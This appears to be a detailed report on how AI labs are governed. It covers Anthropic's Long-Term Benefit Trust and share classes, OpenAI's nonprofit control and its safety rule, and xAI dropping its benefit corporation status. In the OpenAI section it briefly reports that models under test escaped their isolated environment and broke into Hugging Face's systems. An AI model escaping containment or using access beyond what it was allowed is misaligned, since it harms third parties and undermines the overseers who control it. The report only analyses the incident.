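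That leaves advocacy groups and employees as the most likely plaintiffs on the side of safety. An advocacy group could raise $2 million to buy enough stock to sue, but it would know only what the company disclosed. A safety researcher at Anthropic might know far more and already own enough stock, but they would be suing their employer for an order that could reduce the value of their shares.

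## What has Anthropic added to the basic form?

Anthropic has given a trust the power to elect most of its board, and at its November 2026 listing it gave its founders a special share with just over half of the votes on most other matters. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that PBC status was not enough because directors would still answer only to stockholders. Directors who chose safety over profit could obey the law and still lose their seats at the next election.

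The company based its case on externalities, the harms and benefits of a deal to people outside it. Customers who dislike Anthropic's terms can bargain or leave, but the hospital patients in the earlier example can't, because they have no contract with the lab whose model endangers them. Anthropic thought that AI might create larger externalities than any earlier technology, and that the law had not yet adapted.

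Anthropic also wrote that profit and the public benefit usually align, and that it did not expect the trust to interfere in ordinary business. It designed the trust for extreme cases, for example to ensure that leaders have a reason to check new models for catastrophic risks even when a rival might reach the market first. The trust changes who can replace directors, but not directors' duties under section 365.

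### How the trust works

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board picked the original five after a year-long search. The trustees now elect their own successors, though they must consult the directors and the chief executive. The trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware allows, and its purpose matches the company's public benefit. Most trusts instead exist for named beneficiaries, such as a family's children.

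The trust's main power is the right to elect directors, which comes from its Class T stock. Morley and colleagues describe how that power grew from one of the company's five directors to two and then three. The trustees can also request any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

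The company must also warn the trustees before it takes certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post by a pseudonymous writer who read the charter Anthropic filed that September, gives two examples: handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and a transfer of most of the company's shares. The warning requirement doesn't let the trustees veto these steps, but it gives them time to talk to the directors they elected.

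By late October 2026 the trust had four members and an empty seat, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it and is the only one of the original five members still serving. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

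### Five kinds of stock

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock. Two have only one share each, and three carry no right to the company's profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, up to 49.9 percent of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
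| T | The trust (one share) | Elects most of the board | No |
| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers stockholder proposals and the election of directors the trust does not pick. Issuing more Class A stock cannot dilute the founders' 50.1 percent. They also own about 240 million Class A shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company, so their total share of the vote is higher. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, which would leave the founders with about 2 percent of the company's value but still a majority of the vote.

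Some of the donated shares may not give their recipients a vote. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that two irrevocable agreements among the filed contracts let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote the shares of two charities.

Before the listing, Anthropic had to persuade its stockholders to accept the founders' Class F shares, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported. The company told investors that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, but the terms of the shares don't oblige them to vote for safety.

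The founders can vote this share only if a majority of them agree how. Otherwise, its votes follow the split among Class A holders, so the public in effect decides. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company.

### Who picks the seven directors

Stokel-Walker writes that the trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. In Ortutay's account, the trust elects only three on its own. Stockholders elect another three, and the founders in effect choose them because they have most of the votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but to appoint or remove that person it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

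The trust's power helped put a founder on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the company used the exemption to seat Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee. She therefore has a say over the trust's seventh pick.

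In early October, loops counted three directors from the trust: the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former White House official Chris Liddell and the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. The trust's remaining seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The two Amodeis represented the common stockholders, and Yasmin Razavi represented the outside investors who held preferred stock. The new board has no seat reserved for outside investors, so they lost their guaranteed director when the company listed.

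An empty seventh seat favors the founders. The September charter gave the chief executive an extra vote to break ties, unless he had a conflict of interest. If the charter adopted at the listing keeps that rule, Dario Amodei could break a three-to-three tie.

### How others can overrule the trust

Before the listing, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement, according to Morley and colleagues, who helped write the rules. The trustees could also agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors.

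Anthropic called the stockholders' power a "failsafe" because the trust was an experiment and the company wanted a way out if it went wrong. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power, but neither the company nor its lawyers published the percentages, so outsiders could not tell how easily investors might use the failsafe.

The charter gave the trust some protection. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the 2024 version, changing the charter's rules on the trust also required the approval of at least 75 percent of the board. Once the trust had elected three of the five directors, those three could block such a change. But according to the post, the clause did not prevent changes to the trust agreement, a separate document that was then secret. Two years later, loops found no clause in the charter letting stockholders override the trust and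 concluded that this power must be in the trust agreement.

Anthropic made that agreement public on October 26, 2026, as an exhibit to its registration statement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. While the Class F share exists, outside investors cannot win a general vote against the founders unless the founders are deadlocked. The listing therefore seems to have shifted final control from investors to people who work at the company.

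That could be better for safety. A venture fund wants a return, while many of Anthropic's staff joined because they worry about AI, and some would refuse to weaken the trust for a product launch. But employees also own stock that rises with sales, and they tend to trust the leaders who hired them. OpenAI's staff had no formal vote when its board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but they revolted and he was back in four days. Anthropic's employees do have a formal vote, and Rijo reports that they lose their Class E stock if they leave for a competitor, so a rival cannot gain influence over Anthropic by hiring its engineers.

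The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust should outlast the founders' control. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. KSL explains that the board will then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to take over the board through the stockholder vote.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share will end or pass to a holder with no commitment to the mission. In that case, directors would still have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". But they would be back under the basic PBC rules, with only stockholders choosing them, and stockholders might vote to drop PBC status.

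### Who can make the trustees act

If the trustees reappointed the same directors every year without asking about safety, no beneficiaries could sue them, because a purpose trust has none. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the trust agreement lets the trustees, the company and the founders' Class F company enforce it.

Outside stockholders can do so only if, alone or as a group, they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a full year and keep that much until the case ends. Nobody who first bought in the offering could qualify before November 2027. The count leaves out the founders' special share and any stock the trustees own. Class N shares have no votes, so most of the relevant votes are probably Class A. If Class A made up half the company, 10 percent of it would cost about $75 billion at the offering price, whereas $2 million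 of stock is enough to sue the directors for failing to balance competing interests.

Critics of the earlier, unpublished version worried that stockholders could use their right to enforce the trust to subvert it. The 10 percent rule makes that harder for outside investors. But the founders have their own enforcement right, and because the trust's purpose includes balancing profit with the mission, they could use it against trustees they thought were neglecting the company's commercial side.

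### A fight over a release

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that would help criminals break into hospitals. The trust's three directors want to wait six months for a fix, and the founders want to release the model now.

The decision would start with management. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, Dario Amodei and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Sharma says a team also studies how useful each model would be to cyberattackers before release. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee this work, and in October its two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, both came from the trust. They could question the plan, but their oversight role does not in itself let them veto it. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker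 that he had not seen an explicit rule that would send such a decision to the board.

The board can still take over the decision. Delaware law puts directors in charge of the company, so four of them could order a delay and dismiss a chief executive who ignored it. But the trust's directors have only three votes. If the seventh seat were empty, the vote would be tied and the release would go ahead. If it were filled, the result would depend on someone whom both the trustees and the nominating committee had accepted.

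If the seventh director sided with the founders, the trustees could do little. They could not remove that director without the committee's consent, and they have no power over the three directors stockholders elected. Replacing one of their own three would help only if that director had voted for the release, and changing a director takes longer than releasing a model. Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the board would have to replace its members, and might not have the power to replace most of them.

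The result would be different if the seventh director voted to wait. The founders could not remove the trust's directors at a stockholder meeting, because that right belongs to the trust. They would have to persuade the employees to help them overrule the trust, or find a fourth vote on the board. A six-month delay might end before they managed either.

The trustees get a direct vote in one situation. Labs sometimes argue that releasing a risky model adds little danger because competitors' models can already do the same things. When Anthropic relies heavily on that argument, its policy requires both the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report, the document that sets out the case for going ahead. In the hospital example, the founders would need the trustees' consent if they planned to argue that criminals could use a rival's model instead. The Swiss business magazine Bilanz may have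 meant this kind of approval when it wrote that the trust can stop company decisions (Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) carries an article from *The Wall Street Journal*). However, the requirement is in a company policy, which Anthropic can rewrite far more easily than its charter.

The founders and the trust's directors could also argue about the cost of a delay. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue targets, which are blacked out in the published contracts. A long delay could therefore cost the company some of that money as well as sales. It would still owe rent on its chips during the delay, and although it can pay Broadcom with notes, these carry 9 percent annual interest, rising to 13 percent during a breach. The founders could say that a delay threatened the funding on which the mission depends. Mowshowitz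 puts the company's cash at $131 billion, so the directors could answer that few companies had ever been so able to afford a delay.

A lawsuit would probably not settle any of this, because the safe harbor would protect informed directors on either side.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's prospectus has a separate group of risk factors about its governance structure. Lichtenberg quotes a warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that stockholders vote on.

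Buyers of Anthropic stock run two risks that listed PBCs usually disclose to investors. Lemonade, an insurer that listed as a PBC in 2020, warned that its directors might favor the public benefit over stockholders' profit when the two conflicted. It also warned that it might face more derivative suits over the directors' duty to balance competing interests.

The founders' letter mentions forgone revenue, but Mowshowitz thinks that in the filing as a whole Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. He thinks the company would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also thinks its business plan depends on AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Directors who accept that view would see a long pause as a threat to both stockholders and the mission.

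Warnings to investors would help Anthropic in a securities suit, but they do not lower the standard for its directors. A board that never weighed stockholders' interests would still violate section 365(a), even if every buyer had read the prospectus.

### Is the trust an independent check?

Anthropic (2026) presents the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". When the company announced Bernanke's appointment that July, it wrote that the trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. The trustees can also comment publicly, because Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with the trust's own commentary. A listed company would find it hard to ignore a critical commentary.

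In their Ben & Jerry's paper, written before the listing, Fried and Reiter judged Anthropic's model better than OpenAI's, according to Fortune, but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the trust arrangement.

Sceptics doubt that the trust can act against the people who run Anthropic. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that under the filed terms the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence the company mainly through the directors they choose and the advice they give. Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in selecting the first group could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

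The trust is a strong check on impatient investors but a weaker one on founders who misjudge a model. An investor who wanted faster releases could not vote out the trust's directors, and the trustees would gain nothing from a higher share price. This independence from investors answers the complaint with which Anthropic began. Against the founders, the trust has three secure votes out of seven and a say in choosing a fourth, and the founders may be able to overrule it with their employees' help.

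The trust's original five members included Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on keeping AI systems under human control. None of the current four became known for work on AI safety, although Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust is meant to have. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members can still choose directors who take safety researchers seriously. But in a dispute over test results they would have to rely on other people's judgment, and most of the people who know the model best would work for Anthropic.

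## What has OpenAI added to the basic form?

OpenAI's charter forbids directors to consider stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security matters. A committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can also block the release of a model. By contrast, the directors elected by Anthropic's trust may still weigh profit against safety. OpenAI accepted its restrictions so that the attorneys general of Delaware and California would let it reorganize.

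### How the nonprofit kept control

From 2019 the nonprofit's directors ran OpenAI's business through a limited liability company. It capped investors' returns at a set multiple of their money, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to replace this company with a PBC without the cap. The nonprofit would have become a minority stockholder and funded work in health care, education and science. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, trace the plan partly to the Japanese investor SoftBank, which had made new funding conditional on removing the cap.

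The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say because they supervise charities. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. That September, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, the two officials warned the board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025).

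In late October, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to OpenAI's revised plan. California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum with the nonprofit, and Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement with similar conditions.

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns a special class of stock that gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. Other stockholders can remove directors with two-thirds of their own votes, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation picks the replacements. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its public benefit, sell the company or create new stock with voting rights on directors.

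### The safety rule

Under Article III of the PBC's charter, which Fried and Reiter quote, the board "must solely consider the Mission" on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise" and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Directors who follow this rule satisfy their fiduciary duties, and neither they nor the company's officers have "any liability whatsoever" for complying.

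An ordinary PBC board may decide that hospital patients matter more than two billion dollars in sales, but OpenAI's rule requires its board to leave those sales out of the decision. The rule also expressly protects officers, which the safe harbor in section 365(b) does not. If OpenAI's chief executive held back the hospital model on his own authority, he would have a clearer defense than Larkfield's chief executive.

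The rule limits the reasons directors may act on, but it does not determine how they vote. A director who thought faster medical research would do more for humanity than six months of extra protection for hospitals could still vote for release. Because the rule excludes "any other interest", the patients would count only as part of humanity, whereas under section 365(a) the board would have to weigh their interests separately.

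A director could also justify considering money as a means to the mission by arguing, as Anthropic's founders do, that a lab must succeed commercially to lead on safety. The word "solely" counts against that argument, but a judge would struggle to tell a director who cared about the mission's funding from one who cared about the share price.

### What counts as a safety matter

The agreements with the attorneys general only partly define safety and security issues. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, these issues include every decision that members of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee make in that role, and the PBC board's decisions on the same matters. The committee's remit depends on a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024 and a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC, neither of which OpenAI has published.

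The release of a new model clearly falls within the rule. Fried and Reiter expect safety questions to arise in so many AI projects that directors will often be free, or even obliged, to ignore profit. Not For Private Gain, the group that campaigned over the reorganization, however, regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover other decisions in which money and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

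Many decisions are harder to classify as safety matters or not than a release or lobbying. For example, OpenAI might cut its safety team's budget, or promise a business partner a model by a date that leaves little time for testing. The PBC's board would usually be the first to decide whether such a choice was a safety matter, and directors who wanted to consider the cost would have a reason to decide that it was not.

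### What the committee can stop

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, so its members owe their duties to the mission when they act as committee members. The memorandum gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can require precautions, up to halting a release, even if the model stays within OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so it doesn't have to show that the company broke its safety policy.

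The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), he testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He also said that its requests for more data had delayed other models and that nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has disclosed little about when or why the committee made these requests.

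The agreements mention halting releases but not training or internal tests, which can also be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The power to halt releases could not have prevented this. The committee's broader approval right might have, if it covers internal testing, but that depends on a contract that has not been published. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known of earlier escapes. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

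### Can a charter do this?

OpenAI's charter orders its directors to give stockholders' interests no weight in safety matters. This rule seems to conflict with section 365(a), under which a PBC's board "shall" balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company materially affects and the public benefit named in its charter. Directors at Larkfield would breach that duty if they gave stockholders no weight, and no court appears to have decided whether a charter can require directors to do so.

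Delaware law lets a charter define and limit directors' powers, but section 102(b)(1) bars provisions contrary to state law. A challenger could also point to the wording of section 365. Subsection (c), on when a failure to balance counts as bad faith, applies "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides", but subsection (a) has no such exception. This suggests that the legislature did not intend to let companies opt out of balancing.

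OpenAI has two good defenses of the rule. First, the California memorandum describes it as consistent with section 141(a) of the corporation law, under which the board manages the company except as the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Second, the charter presents the rule as the outcome of balancing, since it first states that the board has "considered the appropriate balance" of the three interests. On this theory, OpenAI balanced the interests once for a whole class of decisions, and anyone who bought its stock accepted the result.

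That theory works best if section 365(a) concerns how a board runs the business as a whole. This is one of two possible readings, and Cook did not have to choose between them in *Drakes Landing*. OpenAI's directors still have to balance competing interests on pricing, hiring and most other questions, so they would be balancing in running the company as a whole even if they did not do so in safety decisions. The Delaware Supreme Court has also read section 102(b)(1) broadly. In *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi* (2020), it let charters require stockholders to bring certain securities suits in federal court.

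OpenAI probably has the better argument. A judge would also hesitate to strike down a clause that the state's attorney general had demanded, although her approval does not bind the court. The rule is most vulnerable where a tiny gain in safety would cost stockholders an enormous amount, because the directors could not consider whether the precaution was worth the cost.

If a judge struck the rule down, directors who had delayed a model would need the safe harbor. It protects only informed decisions, and Cook expected PBC directors to inform themselves about all three interests. A board that had obeyed its charter might have avoided estimating the cost to stockholders. Its lawyers could put a sales forecast in the file as a precaution, but the forecast would be evidence that the board had considered money. Either way, the directors would be unlikely to pay damages, because OpenAI's charter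 has an exculpation clause.

### Who could enforce it

The Foundation's committee can withhold approval without going to court, and its board can dismiss PBC directors who put profit first. But as of early September 2026, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so they would be disciplining themselves. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is some evidence that it has done so, at least on the timing of releases.

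The Foundation also has a financial reason to favor speed. It will receive more shares if the PBC's stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee's decisions about releases.

Under the California memorandum, the PBC must give the Foundation the staff, research and access to models that it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Yet Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation works full-time on overseeing the PBC. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If the Foundation lacks staff for oversight, its directors could get them.

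The attorneys general act through the nonprofit, whose directors owe duties to the mission and the public. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the Foundation kept PBC directors who undermined the mission, or if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. No state official has similar power over Anthropic's trust.

The California memorandum requires senior PBC executives to be available to meet the state's lawyers every quarter and a committee of the Foundation's board twice a year. The PBC must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year, whereas an ordinary PBC must give its stockholders a statement every two years. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or any loss of its power to appoint directors. The attorney general can then hire experts at the Foundation's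 expense.

Notice would give the state time to go to court, but not a veto. Disputes over the memorandum go to San Francisco's Superior Court. The state's agreement is with the nonprofit, so if the PBC's directors counted profit in a safety decision, the attorney general would probably have to argue that the nonprofit had broken its commitments. Fried and Reiter doubt that the officials have the will, means or political clout to police OpenAI effectively. Jennings said after the reorganization that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

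OpenAI's stockholders might find it easier to sue over safety than stockholders at other PBCs. Section 367 requires a 2 percent stake for suits over the balancing requirement, but a suit over the safety rule would enforce the charter, so an employee with a few shares could argue that the threshold doesn't apply. Section 365(c), which shields directors who fail to balance, might not apply either. Delaware judges tend to treat a knowing breach of the charter as bad faith, which exculpation does not cover.

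An OpenAI director who wrote that $5 billion in sales justified the danger to hospitals could therefore be more exposed to liability than a Larkfield director who did the same. The OpenAI director would reply that the vote still involved balancing, so the safe harbor and the 2 percent threshold both applied. No court appears to have considered either argument, and the stockholder would still face the usual obstacles to a derivative suit.

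Members of the public cannot enforce the safety rule themselves. The May 2026 verdict against Musk, whose suit concerned OpenAI's founding purpose, did not settle whether the rule is valid or whether the PBC's directors obey it.

### The first year

In its September 2026 review of the conditions, Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation still had its special stock and that nobody had amended the PBC's charter. It rated the safety rule "potentially noncompliant", citing the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. These incidents are weak evidence of a breach, because directors who thought only of the mission could still have supervised their engineers badly. The group has opposed the reorganization from the start, and OpenAI has published too little for a neutral reader to check whether it is complying.

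Other conditions required that, by late October 2026, the Foundation have a second director who did not serve on the PBC's board and the PBC publish its first report. Neither condition had been met by early September. The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

The attorneys general also made the PBC adopt the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that is separate from the company's certificate of incorporation. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and help, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. No other promise by the company would cost its stockholders as much. But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise does not legally bind the PBC, because it is not in the certificate.

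### The Ben & Jerry's risk

Most critics of these arrangements fear that the people who guard a company's mission will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but warn that guardians may also do too much. Guardians who choose their own successors, and whom investors cannot dismiss, may harm both the investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter call this the Ben & Jerry's risk.

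In 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent board announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever lost between $20 billion and $26 billion in market value over the following months, according to Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026). Unilever then gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, against the board's wishes.

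Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. When an executive told the board that it could not have a duty to let the company die, one director answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft in the revolt that brought Altman back. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom they count among the more safety-minded leaders, later founded competing companies.

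In their view, the 2025 reorganization has not removed the risk, because investors still cannot replace the Foundation's directors and the safety rule requires the PBC's board to ignore investors in some decisions. They don't expect another crisis soon, partly because OpenAI's rivals have caught up, so halting an OpenAI project would now protect the public less.

The paper relies on two episodes, and neither proves that guardians had too much power. The OpenAI directors said publicly that they removed Altman because he was not candid with them, and Fried and Reiter concede that safety may not have been the motive. Nobody can know whether the company would have been safer if the board had kept him. The guardians also lost both fights, even though nobody had a formal right to dismiss them. Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

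Nobody appears to have published a direct reply, but others had already drawn a different lesson from OpenAI. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a Harvard Law Review note, suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted from its commitments, since Microsoft and employees the company could not replace were able to reverse the board's decision. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Response* (2025) also cites OpenAI as a case where pressure from outside investors can compromise a mission. On this reading, what directors may legally consider matters less than whether they can withstand people who threaten to withdraw their money or labor.

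OpenAI's record since the reorganization supports that concern more than the fear of overreach. The committee's known interventions were delays that met no resistance, and the two boards remain almost identical. Fried himself told Gioino that the current directors are "probably not going to do anything crazy". He expects the pressure to come from investors if the company goes public. If OpenAI's structure depressed the share price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. California's memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing, so the state could refuse.

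## How easily can a lab drop the status?

A Delaware PBC can become an ordinary company if its board proposes a charter amendment and the holders of a majority of its voting stock approve. Until 2020 the law required two-thirds. Anthropic's founders could probably supply the majority themselves, while OpenAI would also need the written consent of the nonprofit that controls it. Elon Musk's xAI gave up the equivalent status in Nevada, where the law makes it harder to drop, and the public did not learn of it for more than a year.

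### xAI's short time as a benefit corporation

Musk formed X.AI Corp. in Nevada on March 9, 2023, according to *Filing History* (2023) from SilverFlume, the state's business portal. The portal lists the founding document as that of a for-profit company. Nevada benefit corporations are also for-profit, so the record does not show whether xAI was one from the beginning. The Information reported the benefit corporation status based on a filing the company made in late November 2023.

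The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* gives xAI's purpose as creating a "material positive impact on society and the environment". That wording comes straight from the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B*, the state's benefit corporation law, which uses it to define the general public benefit that every such company must pursue. The phrase did not commit xAI to anything specific about AI or its safety.

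xAI had given up the status by May 9, 2024, after at most fourteen months as a benefit corporation and possibly less than six. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts that CNBC reported the change in August 2025 from records filed with Nevada's secretary of state. A video summary on Dailymotion credits the discovery to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group that accused xAI of using the status for publicity and then abandoning it. xAI appears not to have explained the change publicly.

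When xAI dropped its public benefit status, Musk was suing OpenAI for putting profit ahead of its mission. A year later, in May 2025, his lawyer Marc Toberoff was still describing xAI in that dispute as "a public benefit corporation". If the founder's own lawyer did not know about the change, customers and employees were unlikely to find out.

CNBC found that xAI had not delivered the annual reports that Nevada requires. The law gives a company 120 days after the end of its financial year to send one. If xAI's year ended in December, its first report was due on April 29, 2024, and it dropped its benefit corporation status no later than about ten days after that. Even if xAI started late and had little to report, it would still have had to choose an outside standard and assess itself against it.

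A month after xAI dropped the status, it began running dozens of natural gas turbines at its Memphis data center, according to MediaPost. The pollution controls that xAI and its supplier had promised were still not in place by August 2025. Keeping the status would probably not have stopped the turbines. Nevada's benefit corporation law requires directors to consider the local community and the environment, but directors who considered both and went ahead would have complied. Residents could not have sued under that law, and the legal fight over the turbines concerns the Clean Air Act, which applies to every company.

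### From xAI to SpaceX

xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Musk controlled all three companies. Under SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), xAI's Nevada holding company first became a SpaceX subsidiary and then merged into a limited liability company, X.AI Holdings LLC, which SpaceX owns outright.

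xAI, the lab that makes the chatbot Grok, is now part of SpaceX, which is not a PBC. Musk said in May 2026 that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and that its products would become SpaceXAI (China Daily, *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company*, 2026). SpaceX is an ordinary Texas corporation whose shares began trading on June 12, 2026 (SpaceX, 2026).

Dropping benefit corporation status before the merger made xAI's deal much easier to approve. The merger agreement required approval from holders of a majority of the voting power and of a majority of the preferred stock. If the holding company had been a benefit corporation, a merger that ended the status would have needed two-thirds of each of its eight classes and series with shares outstanding, including stock without votes. The smallest, a limited-voting common stock, had about 7.1 million shares, so holders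 of slightly more than a third of them could have blocked the merger. At the $75.46 a share that SpaceX offered employees who preferred cash, that third was worth about $179 million and the whole company about $240 billion.

In May 2024 xAI had fewer investors to persuade. Nevada lets stockholders approve a change in writing without a meeting, so a private company with friendly investors can drop the status without any outsider noticing.

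### Nevada's rules and Delaware's

On paper Nevada asks more of a company than Delaware does, especially when it wants to leave.

| | Nevada benefit corporation | Delaware PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Vote to leave | Two-thirds of every class and series | Majority of the voting stock, unless the charter requires more |
| Report | Every year, to stockholders and on the company's website | At least every two years, to stockholders |
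| Measure of progress | A standard from an independent body | Standards the board chooses |
| Who can sue over the public benefit | The company, a director, a stockholder with 2 percent of a class, certain owners of a parent company, or anyone the charter names | Stockholders with 2 percent of the company, or $2 million of stock if it is listed |
| Officers | Must consider the public's interests | Section 365 mentions only directors |

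The law requires only that xAI assess itself every year against an outsider's standard, although The Decoder wrote that an outsider would have to do the assessment. The law expressly exempts the result from audit and certification.

Directors of a Nevada benefit corporation must "consider" a list of interests that includes employees, customers, society and the global environment. They do not have to put any of these first unless the company has said in advance that it gives priority to a specific benefit named in its charter. Delaware has no such provision, so OpenAI's charter rule requiring directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests on safety matters depends on an argument that Delaware law allows it. Nevada's statute clearly permits a lab to give safety priority in its charter, although directors would still have to consider stockholders.

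A lawsuit would be somewhat easier to start and pay for in Nevada than in Delaware. A single director can bring one, which no Delaware PBC director can do under section 367, and the judge can order the other side to pay the plaintiff's legal fees if a breach was unjustified. But directors don't owe damages for the company's failure to create a public benefit, and Nevada generally makes them pay only for fraud, intentional misconduct or knowing violations of the law.

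None of these rights would have helped much at xAI. Its holding company had only one director when it agreed to merge with SpaceX, so no other director could object, and any stockholder with 2 percent of a class was likely to be an investor who had chosen to back Musk.

### How a company leaves the Delaware form

To drop the status, the board must first adopt a resolution that sets out the charter amendment and declares it advisable. If stockholders then approve the amendment, the company files it with the state. Stockholders cannot start the process themselves. If investors in Larkfield, an invented lab, wanted to turn it into an ordinary company after it stopped building frontier models, they would have to persuade or replace its directors before the vote.

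This vote was once much harder to win. The original 2013 statute required two-thirds of the outstanding shares of each class, voting or nonvoting, for a PBC to give up its status or amend its public benefit. Becoming a PBC required 90 percent of each class, and stockholders who objected to the conversion could demand appraisal, in which the company buys their shares at a price set by a court. In 2015 Delaware lowered both thresholds to two-thirds of the voting stock and cut back appraisal at listed companies.

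The 2020 amendments repealed the special votes and the special appraisal right. Section 363 of the Delaware Code, which used to contain them, now deals only with mergers between PBCs and nonprofits. Dropping the status now falls under the general rule for charter amendments, which requires a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote.

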